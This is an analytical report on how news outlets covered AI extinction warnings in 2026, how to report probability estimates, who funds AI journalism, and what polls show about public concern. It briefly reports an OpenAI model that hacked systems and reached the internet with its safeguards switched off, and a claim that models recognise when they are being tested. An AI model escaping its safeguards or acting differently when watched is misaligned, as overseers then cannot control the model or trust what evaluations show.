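Bode, who writes a newsletter about technology and media, thought the coverage was dreadful. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) accused advertising-funded news organisations of repeating an unsupported claim by people unqualified to make it. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) argued that the technology industry had steered the story. In his view, talk of doom makes software seem more powerful than it is, prepares the public for laws that protect the biggest companies, and distances executives from their own decisions.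 He also objected to outlets, including The New York Times, treating Coxon as a brave whistleblower.

He was right about the word "whistleblower". Coxon told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would force it to. That is an insider's opinion about the future, but readers of the headline could easily have expected evidence of misconduct.

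Bode's central objection, however, rests on a misreading of the warning, which he describes as a claim that software will gain human-level awareness and then kill everyone. The posts that news outlets quoted were about superintelligence and whether people could control it, and neither Coxon nor Hubinger mentioned awareness in them. A system that can hack computers doesn't need to be conscious to do damage. Bode himself accepts that AI has made cyberattacks much faster and that criminals could use it to develop biological weapons.

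The science writer Philip Ball makes a more precise complaint in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but says journalists didn't know how to question them. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the recent hacking by an OpenAI model. Ball thinks the interviewer should have replied, "so that's it? That's all you've got?" He also complains that no one seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number.

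Journalists should also have questioned the hacking more closely. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Staff could have turned the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. A worried researcher might answer that a company failing to notice what its own model is doing is exactly the problem. Readers needed Mitchell's facts to follow either argument, but many reports said only that the model had "gone rogue".

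Some journalists admitted they could not judge the claims. In a note added to their story, Axios founders Mike Allen and Jim VandeHei called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". They published anyway because they thought legislators should know what AI's creators feared. They also wrote that their reporters had spoken to dozens of people inside the labs, who had sounded increasingly frightened for months. In Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026), a columnist conceded that journalists had little idea how serious the threat was, and asked how people who cover everything from politics to war were supposed to judge it when the experts disagreed.

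The most common defence of the coverage was that researchers had been saying the same thing for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or marketing because it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. But Hinton, Musk and Amodei had all given similar figures earlier. That is good evidence that the labs didn't invent the fear for the share sale, but much weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because people can be sincerely wrong for a long time.

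The defence is also awkward for newsrooms, because if the warning was old, editors had several earlier chances to explain it calmly. Most of their audience first heard about it from a programme that opened with "Doomsday warning!"

### Did it distract from harms that already exist?

Natasha Lennard argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) that, whatever anyone believes about extinction, talk of existential risk gives executives a convenient way to avoid discussing known harms. She found the timing suspicious because the public was uniting against data centres and New York's schools were restricting AI in classrooms. Marx (2026), in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, called the extinction scenarios science fiction and wanted reporters to cover the people generative AI was already hurting. In France, Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va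 tous nous tuer*, called the coverage a failure of journalism that had delighted the industry.

Ball's list of neglected dangers includes fraud, sexual images of children, forged political videos and copyright violations. Most of these belong on an AI safety beat, so a permanent reporter could cover both them and the extinction debate. But an evening bulletin has limited time, and one that spends its first five minutes on extinction warnings will have less time for fraud.

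Lennard herself mentions that AI companies' share prices fell during the panic, which is some evidence against the idea that the executives gained from it. But a few days of share prices prove little, and a company might accept a temporary fall in return for favourable regulation. If Lichtenberg is right about data centres, anger about existing harms helped the extinction warnings spread, so the two concerns may have strengthened each other rather than competed. Researchers have tested the distraction claim in experiments, which are better evidence than either columnist's impression.

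Conservative critics also suspected the companies of this motive. Bonilla, writing for the watchdog site NewsBusters, accused broadcasters of campaigning for regulatory capture, in which companies get rules written to suit themselves. He preferred CBS's coverage, which he thought had let viewers decide. In Allaham and colleagues' data, right-leaning outlets had shown more interest in extinction than left-leaning ones, but after Trump called the danger a hoax, some conservative commentators mocked other journalists for covering it. Two or three columns don't establish a trend, but reporters should probably not assume that either party will keep its current view of AI risk.

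### Did reporters know enough?

The philosopher Émile Torres accused reporters of failing to research the people they interviewed. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026), published on 2 November, Torres argues that the leading AI companies grew out of a movement that wants to remake humanity and colonise space. Torres, who belonged to this movement from 2009 to 2019, calls it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that include transhumanism, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously).

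Torres argues that "existential risk" means different things to different people. On Torres's reading, the term as Bostrom introduced it covers anything that would prevent a vast posthuman civilisation. A lab using that definition could regard the replacement of our species by digital descendants as a success, while most viewers of the evening news would call it extinction. Torres says every reporter on the subject should be able to answer seven questions from memory, and names Kelsey Piper, Shakeel Hashim and Ezra Klein as among the few who know about the movement.

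AI reporters should know this history, just as a political reporter would be expected to know where a party's ideas came from. It can explain why some sources care so much about the distant future. But a forecast can be correct whatever its author's philosophy. Torres's claim that all the major labs emerged directly from one movement is also contested, and many of the people the acronym describes reject it. A reporter would learn more from asking a source, "Do you count it as a good outcome if humans no longer exist but our digital successors flourish?" than from the label.

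In the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Hugh Linehan (2026) complained that media coverage of the AI debate had left people "uncomfortably short on answers". O'Connell wanted those issuing warnings to name a project to shut down or a person to punish. Reporters can ask the same of every source who says the industry is out of control.

Nobody knows whether AI will cause human extinction, and a newspaper that gave a definite answer because its readers demanded one would mislead them. In February, The Irish Times' *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* (2026) warned against the opposite fault, "incurious scepticism". Reporters can explain clearly what is known, what the experts disagree about, and which future events would change the experts' minds.

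### Three figures in one Axios article

Numbers made the September warnings easy to repeat. AI researchers use "p(doom)" to mean a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, and the term rarely comes with a fixed definition. Axios's article on the extinction debate gives three such estimates close together.

| | Evan Hubinger | Geoffrey Hinton | Dario Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
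| **Figure** | Over 10% | 10–20% | 25% |
| **Outcome** | AI kills all humans | Human extinction | Things go "really, really badly" |
| **Time limit** | Ten years | None given | None given |
| **When he said it** | September 2026 | No date given | 2025 |
| **Position** | Leads alignment science at Anthropic | Left Google in 2023 | Runs Anthropic |

The figures measure different things, so they don't show that Amodei is the most worried and Hubinger the least.

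Take the missing time limit first. Suppose Hinton meant the next 30 years and the risk were the same every year. The chance of extinction in the first ten years would then be:

P(10 years) = 1 − (1 − P(30 years))^(1/3)

For 10–20% over 30 years, this gives about 3.5–7.2% over ten years, which is lower than Hubinger's estimate. If Hinton meant a century, the same method gives about 1.0–2.2%. If he meant ten years, the two men roughly agree. The method assumes an equal risk every year, which is unrealistic because the danger would presumably be greatest around the time someone built superintelligence. Still, the meaning of "10–20%" depends heavily on the time period, which the article left out.

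The outcome Amodei described is also broader than extinction. Things could go really, really badly without killing everyone, for example if a dictator used AI to take permanent control of a country. If everyone died in half of Amodei's bad outcomes, his chance of extinction would be 12.5%; if everyone died in a fifth of them, it would be 5%. Both shares are hypothetical, and only Amodei could supply the real one. Axios was well placed to ask him, because he had given Axios his original estimate.

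Reports also differed on which outcome Hinton's figure referred to. Axios called it the chance of human extinction, while Lichtenberg's article in Fortune called it the odds of "AI-driven catastrophe" and dated it to around the time Hinton left Google in 2023. A catastrophe could kill a million people without causing extinction. A reporter using the figure should check the original interview.

Averaging the three numbers, or printing them as a range from 10% to 25%, would combine different outcomes over different periods. The article does usefully explain that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. It compares hearing the figure outside a lab to hearing a Boeing safety chief announce before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison captures why people were shocked, but aircraft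 have decades of crash statistics, and Hubinger had no comparable data.

Reporters can drop a forecast's conditions as easily as its dates. The same article quotes Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, as expecting people to lose control permanently *if* they build superintelligence without better alignment. In that case, he wrote, most people could die. Someone could agree with him and still put the overall risk at 1%, because they expect better alignment or no superintelligence, so the headline "OpenAI director expects humanity to lose control of AI" would be false.

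### Reporting a forecast nobody can check yet

The simplest protection is to say exactly who made the forecast and in what capacity. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) did this better than most. It said that Hubinger had given a personal estimate, that Anthropic had made no such forecast, and that nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event. It explained that the news was his willingness to give the estimate in his own name, whether or not the number was right.

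A newspaper could do the same in two sentences: "Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, personally thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Other researchers think the risk is far lower." It should then give his reasoning or report that he declined to explain it.

Ball wrote that the estimate seemed plucked from thin air and that probabilities don't work that way. People do often use a probability to express how strongly they believe something about a single event, such as an election. But a useful estimate has parts that an interviewer can ask about. Here is an invented example:

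60% (someone builds superintelligence within ten years) × 50% (nobody has learned to align it by then) × 40% (it then kills everyone) = 12%

A reporter can use these numbers to find out where another expert disagrees, which asking only "How worried should we be?" would not reveal. According to The Next Web, some researchers put the risk at effectively zero because they don't think the field is heading for such a jump in ability. If they put the first number at 2% and accept the other two, their answer is 0.4%. The disagreement is then about how fast AI will improve, and reporters can cover the evidence on that.

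This also helps with false balance. Quoting both sides is fairer here than it was in climate coverage, but readers learn very little from one worried researcher paired with one calm one. Reporters would do better to say which step each researcher doubts and whether many of their colleagues agree. Some opponents don't belong in that part of the story. Trump's "hoax" comment was important political news, but viewers learned nothing from it about whether people can control superintelligence. Mitchell would have been a far better guest on that question.

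Much of what the Anthropic researchers said was open to ordinary reporting, even though their forecast was not.

| Claim | Who made it | What a reporter could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers believe AI could kill everyone | Coxon | Ask many employees at several labs, including those who disagree |
| Senior staff are more worried | Marks | Compare answers from junior and senior staff |
| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Hubinger | Read the company's safety policy and ask it for the plan |
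| Models know when people are testing them | Coxon | Compare system cards and ask outside evaluators |
| The chance of extinction within ten years is over 10% | Hubinger | Ask how he reached it and who disagrees |

Only the last row cannot be checked yet. The third was a remarkable admission about a company preparing to sell shares, and a reporter could have pursued it without taking a view on extinction. Bengio and colleagues had already documented the fourth.

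Readers also need to know what sources stand to gain. Axios asked Coxon about this and learned that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Bode's remark that Coxon spoke up only after making a small fortune therefore needs qualifying, since none of that money came from Anthropic shares. The OpenAI shares don't suggest an obvious motive either, because they might rise if his warning made AI sound powerful or fall if it led to a pause. A reporter can state the holding and let readers judge. Reporters should ask sceptics the same question, since an investor who calls the risk zero may own a lot of AI stock.

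Newsrooms should also revisit old extinction forecasts, though this is difficult. Nobody could do it after an extinction, and survival may barely distinguish between forecasts. Suppose one researcher gives a 10% chance of extinction by September 2036 and another gives 1%. If humanity survives, the first will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%. Someone who had trusted the two equally would then favour the second by only about 52 to 48.

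Reporters therefore need predictions that can be checked sooner. They could ask Hubinger what he expects AI systems to be doing by the end of 2027, and what he would have to see by then to lower his estimate. They should record his exact words, the date, the conditions and any definitions. Ball's article includes the claim that most AI predictions have been wrong, and a newsroom that kept such records could test it by counting how many predictions failed.

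According to Hashim, many people at AI companies expected to build AGI within two years, and those two years are now up. Reporters could call those people this month and ask whether they think they were right. The answers will depend heavily on what each of them meant by AGI, so anyone who didn't write down those definitions in 2024 will have trouble holding the forecasters to them.

The critics have also made forecasts, including one that reporters can check in January 2028. In September, Bode predicted that 2027 would bring a wave of AI laws that protect the biggest companies, and no regulation in the public interest.

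## Outside funding and newsrooms' conflicts of interest

Critics of the September coverage scrutinised what Coxon and the lab leaders might gain from it, but news organisations also have a stake in AI. Several employ reporters whose pay comes from donors worried about an AI catastrophe, and some publishers have sold their archives to OpenAI or sued it.

### How the Tarbell Center works

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, where Hashim edits the publication Transformer, is a nonprofit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022. Its main programme trains reporters, places them in newsrooms and pays them. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, fellows take a full-time remote course in AI and journalism from June, meet for a week of workshops, and then work at a news organisation from September to May. Some stay for an extra year.

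In the 2026 round, Tarbell offered early-career fellows $60,000 to $80,000 and senior fellows $90,000 to $110,000, according to *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026). For 2027–28 it has raised the range to between $75,000 and $135,000. The host newsroom gets a full-time reporter without paying the salary. Hosts have included TIME, Bloomberg, The Guardian, NBC News and the Los Angeles Times. *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical Washington Examiner article from November 2025, reports that the programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

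Tarbell also gives freelancers and staff reporters grants of $1,000 to $20,000, which can pay for their time (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*). Its grants have supported an investigation of the arms company Anduril and an MIT Technology Review project on AI's energy use, neither of which is about extinction.

Most of the money comes from one foundation. In a database of AI safety grants, Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists about $26 million in donations to the center since 2022. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of it. The foundation manages the fortunes of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another 8% came from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding journalism, many of these reporting jobs would probably disappear.

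### Do fellows get permanent jobs?

A nine-month placement helps create a standing beat only if the newsroom then takes over paying for the job. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, the Tarbell Center wrote that 42% of its full-time fellowship alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets, and it counted 25 placements. If the alumni all came from those placements, 42% would be five people out of 12, eight out of 19 or ten out of 24.

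The figure sensibly excludes people whose extra year Tarbell was paying for. But it doesn't show whether the host or another outlet hired the people it counts, whether they still cover AI, or whether they would have found similar jobs anyway. Tarbell was also trying to raise money when it published the number.

The clearest success is Harry Booth, who arrived at TIME as a Tarbell fellow and is now one of its AI correspondents. TIME had hosted four fellows by the end of 2025. A less committed newsroom could take a new fellow every year and never create a staff job. It would always have somebody on the beat, but each fellow would arrive with few contacts and leave soon after making them.

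Outside money can also protect coverage of one subject while a newsroom cuts others. NBC News took on its Tarbell fellow in September 2025 and announced major layoffs a month later.

### The NBC News dispute

On 10 October 2025, Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at Encode, a three-person policy nonprofit, accused OpenAI of having used intimidation to undermine California's SB 53 while legislators were debating it. He said the company was using its legal battle with Elon Musk as a pretext, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025).

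Five days later, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas in the Musk case, which they considered far too broad. Tyler Johnston, who founded one of the groups, said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee his group had spoken to, according to Futurism. Reporters also rely on former employees as sources.

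A Tarbell fellow wrote the NBC story. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, had donated to Tarbell. That December, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who paid for the reporting, though not about the reporting itself. NBC then added a disclosure which, according to the Washington Examiner, explained that Tarbell paid the fellow's salary and that the institute was one of Tarbell's funders.

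The institute had given Tarbell $150,000, about 0.6% of the total in Manifund's database. The grant is unlikely to have bought a story at NBC, especially since Calvin had already made his accusation publicly. But readers couldn't weigh the connection until NBC disclosed it. Tarbell names its larger donors, so an editor could have found the link by comparing that list with the groups in the draft. OpenAI was right that the story needed a disclosure, but the omission wasn't evidence that the subpoenas were proper.

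Crosson told Tani that fellows and their hosts had "total autonomy", and that it was telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of TIME, said the foundation had no involvement in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media, who wouldn't discuss them on the record, said the outlets' own editors supervised the fellows. OpenAI declined to comment.

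Tani's employer, Semafor, briefly took a Tarbell fellow in 2025 but ended the agreement before publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani asked an expert on ethics in nonprofit media about the arrangement, who had ties to one of the organisations involved and declined to answer. He concluded that fellows had produced real scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but he still thought editors should hesitate before accepting journalists paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view.

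Many editors have readily partnered with the Tarbell Center, whose partner newsrooms included NPR, CNBC and USA Today by autumn 2026. In October it announced a fund that will give newsrooms and new media ventures at least $10 million by the end of 2027. That would pay for an editor and two reporters for about 15 years, at $650,000 a year. According to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026), the first grants were $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a show that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton present in partnership with NPR.

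Roose said Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer, but this is weak evidence because he and Newton had just accepted Tarbell's money. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that Crosson described two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell discloses donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

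### How far a firewall helps

An editorial firewall is a rule that those who pay for journalism have no say in what is covered or how. Critics of Tarbell argue that donors with a particular view of AI risk decide who gets trained, and that the subjects those reporters choose then tilt the news, even if no one tells them what to cover. A firewall only partly answers this argument, because it bars donors from directing coverage but not from influencing who gets trained.

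The donors have a position on AI risk. Open Philanthropy granted $575,000 to support the fellowship as part of its work on growing "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". Moskovitz signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Tarbell wants every major newsroom to have a team that understands the "societal-scale risks" of advanced AI.

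Some donors may also have a financial interest. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile and partisan article, calls Moskovitz a major shareholder in Anthropic. Tallinn was also an early investor in the company. A firewall can't change what donors believe or own, but a newsroom can tell readers about both when a funded reporter writes about Anthropic or one of its rivals.

The critics are also largely right about selection, although Tarbell and the newsrooms make the choice, not the donors directly. Tarbell tests and interviews applicants before any newsroom interviews them. A newsroom can turn down a candidate but never meets those Tarbell has already rejected. Tarbell says it looks for journalistic excellence and an understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment".

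Those criteria are hard to separate here. Tarbell's fundraising appeal attributed journalists' scepticism about powerful AI and its risks partly to their failure to engage deeply with the evidence. An interviewer who believes that could sincerely mistake a well-read sceptic for an uninformed one. The Dossier makes a related point about the reporting grants. Judges score the applications and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree, so Tarbell exercises editorial power before anyone starts writing and before its firewall takes effect.

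Topic selection can change coverage even when the firewall works perfectly. Suppose a newspaper publishes 400 stories about AI in a year, 20 of them about safety. It then takes a funded fellow, who writes 60 more, half of them about safety:

share before = 20 ÷ 400 = 5%

share after = (20 + 30) ÷ (400 + 60) ≈ 10.9%

Those stories could all be accurate, and the newspaper's own editors could have approved them. Whether the extra stories distort the paper's coverage or correct it depends on how much coverage AI safety deserves. Anyone who thinks newsrooms have neglected the subject will welcome them.

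The evidence that this has happened is thin. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found safety and regulation among their most frequent topics. It gave no counts and did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also write about those topics. Its examples included deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres, the kind of present harms that critics of extinction warnings want reporters to cover. The priorities for Tarbell's new fund include lobbying, AI incidents, jobs, China and the technology's "transformative potential".

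A more convincing study would compare a desk's stories before, during and after a fellowship with those of a similar desk that never had a fellow, and would also check their accuracy. The closest thing to evidence on accuracy comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research. He wrote that Tarbell journalists who interviewed him had read the research, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than the average reporter. But he wrote this to explain why he was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell.

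Tarbell later returned that money and the other donations it had raised through Manifund, $28,650 in all, after Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. So Tarbell will give up money that might embarrass it, although this was only about 0.1% of what it had received.

Ordinary standards for nonprofit news allow donors to favour a subject. AJI, the institute that publishes the American political news site NOTUS, follows a widely used code that lets newsrooms accept "donations to support the coverage of particular topics" but gives donors no right to review the stories. The news agency AP tries to limit donors' influence over subjects by first deciding what to cover and then looking for foundations that fund such work. This protects a newsroom better than a firewall alone, although an editor short of money may still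 gradually adopt priorities that resemble a foundation's.

Tarbell's new institutional grants could reduce the selection problem, because a newsroom can use one to recruit its own reporters. They also make the newsroom more dependent on Tarbell, since losing $500,000 could close a team, while an editor can manage the loss of a fellow without much trouble.

### Other foundations

The Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that funds reporting, supports AI journalism from a very different position. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduced nine journalists in September 2026, who can each receive up to $25,000 and will investigate surveillance, governments' use of AI models and the construction of physical infrastructure. In the announcement, the center criticised large technology companies for "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives".

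The objection that Tarbell's donors have opinions therefore applies to the Pulitzer Center as well. The Center also requires its fellows to write an "impact plan" that sets out from the start who could use their findings. That requirement is arguably closer to advocacy than anything in Tarbell's published rules. One of the nine fellows works at The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which has also hosted a Tarbell fellow. Taking money from funders who disagree with each other may protect a newsroom better than looking for a funder with no opinions.

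Other foundations support technology reporting more broadly. The investigative newsroom Proof News lists the Omidyar Network, set up by eBay's founder and his wife, among its funders in *Donors*. It also lists DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google. Humanity AI, a joint fund of several foundations, included journalism in its first round of grants, which totaled more than $18 million, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

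Foundations have funded climate and health reporting for years. In 2022, the AP announced more than $8 million in grants over three years for climate coverage, enough to hire about 20 journalists. KFF, an American health policy organisation, runs its own newsroom and lets other outlets republish its stories. Such funding can support serious specialist reporting on a large scale, but it also gives foundations some say in which subjects receive that reporting.

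Academic research supports the concern that funding influences which subjects newsrooms cover more than the fear that funders tell journalists what to write. For *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed journalists and foundation staff involved in nonprofit international news. They found that foundations did not try to dictate content, but that their funding gave journalists new administrative work and encouraged longer, "impactful" stories on particular themes. AI reporting may differ, since it attracts far more commercial interest than nonprofit international news.

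### OpenAI's grants to newsrooms

OpenAI was already funding journalism when it complained about the NBC reporter's salary. Richard Tofel, a former president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, calls OpenAI the largest corporate supporter of American journalism. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) estimates that American newsrooms have received $25 million in cash from the company over the last few years, many times what Microsoft or Google gave. Anthropic had not started making such grants.

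Much of this money helps newsrooms use AI. In October 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft each gave $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in software credits to an AI programme at the Lenfest Institute, a journalism nonprofit, according to ProPublica. The Seattle Times, which is also one of Tarbell's partner newsrooms, planned to use the technology to help sell advertising, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024). In September 2026, OpenAI alone added another $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*. The company also renewed its support for local nonprofit newsrooms with more than $5 million, according to American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support*.

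| Funder | Amount | What it mainly pays for | The funder's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tarbell Center** | At least $10 million by the end of 2027, plus fellowships | Reporting on AI | Its main donor wants to reduce catastrophic risk |
| **Pulitzer Center** | Up to $25,000 for each of nine fellows | Investigations of AI's current effects | It opposes "extinction narratives" |
| **OpenAI** | $25 million in cash so far | Newsrooms' use of AI | It sells AI and is in court against publishers |

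Tarbell's money is tied more closely to the reporting than OpenAI's, because it pays the person who writes the story. OpenAI has a more direct interest in what the story says, since bad coverage could drive away customers or lead to stricter laws. Its software credits also get newsrooms using its products, which they may find inconvenient to give up.

Ben Werdmuller took part in the Lenfest programme as ProPublica's senior director of technology. In *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (2026), he writes that he never felt he had to abandon the newsroom's careful approach to AI. But he was describing how ProPublica used AI, so his experience is weak evidence of whether reporters elsewhere cover the company less critically.

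Tofel is confident that editors can resist funders because he has often watched them do it, but he thinks the temptation grows with the size of the gift. He advises newsrooms to name OpenAI as the source of the money even when it arrives through an intermediary, and to spend comparable effort investigating AI companies. He also warns them not to count on the money, since Facebook was once a major funder of news and stopped. Tofel discloses that he has occasionally consulted for both nonprofits that pass on OpenAI's grants.

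### Licensing deals, lawsuits and owners

Publishers also do business with AI companies. In June 2024, TIME agreed to give OpenAI access to its 101-year archive. That same week, the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, according to ABC News' *News nonprofit sues ChatGPT maker OpenAI and Microsoft for 'exploitative' copyright infringement*. The New York Times had sued both companies in December 2023.

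A publisher that relies on payments from OpenAI may not want to annoy it, while one that is suing the company may welcome evidence that it is reckless. Reporters usually take no part in the negotiations or lawsuits, but they and the editors who assign stories know about them.

No published study seems to have measured whether licensing deals or lawsuits change coverage of AI safety. Vox is one useful case. Its parent company announced a licensing deal with OpenAI on 29 May 2024, 12 days after Vox published Kelsey Piper's first story about OpenAI's exit agreements. The two companies were presumably already negotiating, yet Vox published that story and a damaging follow-up. This is encouraging, but outsiders can't know how many stories a newsroom's editors decided not to pursue.

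Researchers could look for an effect by comparing publishers that signed deals with those that did not:

effect = (change at publishers with deals) − (change at publishers without deals)

Suppose that after the deals, the share of OpenAI stories that were mainly critical fell from 40% to 33% at publishers that had signed and from 40% to 38% at the others. The estimated effect of signing would be a drop of 5 percentage points, the difference between the two declines. Publishers choose whether to sign, and those already friendlier to AI might be more likely to do so. Researchers would therefore have to check that the two groups' coverage had been moving in the same direction before the deals.

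Owners' interests are just as hard to assess. Jeff Bezos owns The Washington Post, and Amazon, which he founded, has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Vicsek and colleagues found that the Post was much less favourable to AI than The Wall Street Journal in 2021 and 2022, which counts against the idea that Bezos was shaping its coverage then. But Amazon had not yet invested in Anthropic, so the finding doesn't rule out later influence. The Post dismissed its Amazon reporter in February 2026, but the dismissal is less suspicious because it was part of mass layoffs.

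TIME has several of these interests. It has hosted Tarbell fellows, licensed its archive to OpenAI and built a business in AI events. Marc Benioff, who bought the magazine with his wife in 2018, runs Salesforce, a software company that has invested in Anthropic. TIME nevertheless published its unflattering story about Anthropic's safety policy. Each of these conflicts could affect a different story, so they don't cancel out. The archive deal might make an editor cautious about covering OpenAI's finances, for example, while Salesforce's investment might matter more in a story about Anthropic.

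An editorial firewall protects reporters less from an owner than from a donor. A newsroom can refuse a grant with unacceptable conditions, but an owner can close a desk to save money without mentioning any story.

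## What surveys and experiments show about the audience

Owners who want to save money will find it harder to close an AI safety desk that readers would miss. Supporters of the beat can point to polls in which most people say they are worried about AI. But worried people may not follow news about it, those who do may not open a long story about safety testing, and those who read that story may never pay a newspaper. Pollsters have measured worry far more often than attention, reading or paying.

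### How worried people are

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, to 52% by the following August. AI coverage surged in roughly the same months, so alarming news may have contributed. But millions of people were also trying a chatbot for the first time, and Pew's figures can't separate the two effects. The share has since stayed between 50% and 52% through three more years of heavy coverage.

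Pew's question doesn't mention catastrophe, so a parent annoyed about AI-written homework counts as concerned. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Because the wording was "could potentially", even someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand might reasonably share that concern. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. A beat that covered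 only loss of control would therefore miss harmful use of AI by humans, which concerned most respondents more.

The September warnings seem to have changed general attitudes very little. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the figure was 55% in March, up 11 points in a year. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans held that view. About two-thirds had told Pew the same in February, though this comparison is rough because the pollsters differ. Neither question was about extinction, and the warnings may have changed more minds on that subject.

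Americans' concern about AI ending humanity now differs by politics. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Three years later, the figures are 61% and 44%. A newspaper with mostly liberal readers would probably now find more interest in the subject than one with mostly conservative readers.

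People who worry about AI often use it too. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users in an August survey were worried. These users might want practical stories about what their AI tools get wrong.

Most of this evidence is American. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), a Gallup report, found that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries. But worry was high in the Western countries, so editors in London or New York have audiences that are more anxious than the world average.

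### How AI ranks against other concerns

AI tends to rank well below other problems when pollsters list them together. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were American voters' top priorities before the November 2026 midterm elections. In *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*, Khatib (2026) reported that half of registered voters called the economy "extremely important", and half said the same of healthcare. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which living costs also ranked well ahead of AI.

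Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional aides in April which three issues would matter most to voters. Inflation was on 93% of their lists, and AI or data centres were on 6%. These were guesses about voters, made five months before the extinction warnings, but the aides also help decide which issues Congress takes up.

But a low ranking is a weak argument against a beat. The same aides put national security and foreign policy on only 23% of their lists, yet newspapers have covered those subjects daily for generations. Voters rank what they want a government to fix, which is different from what they want to read about.

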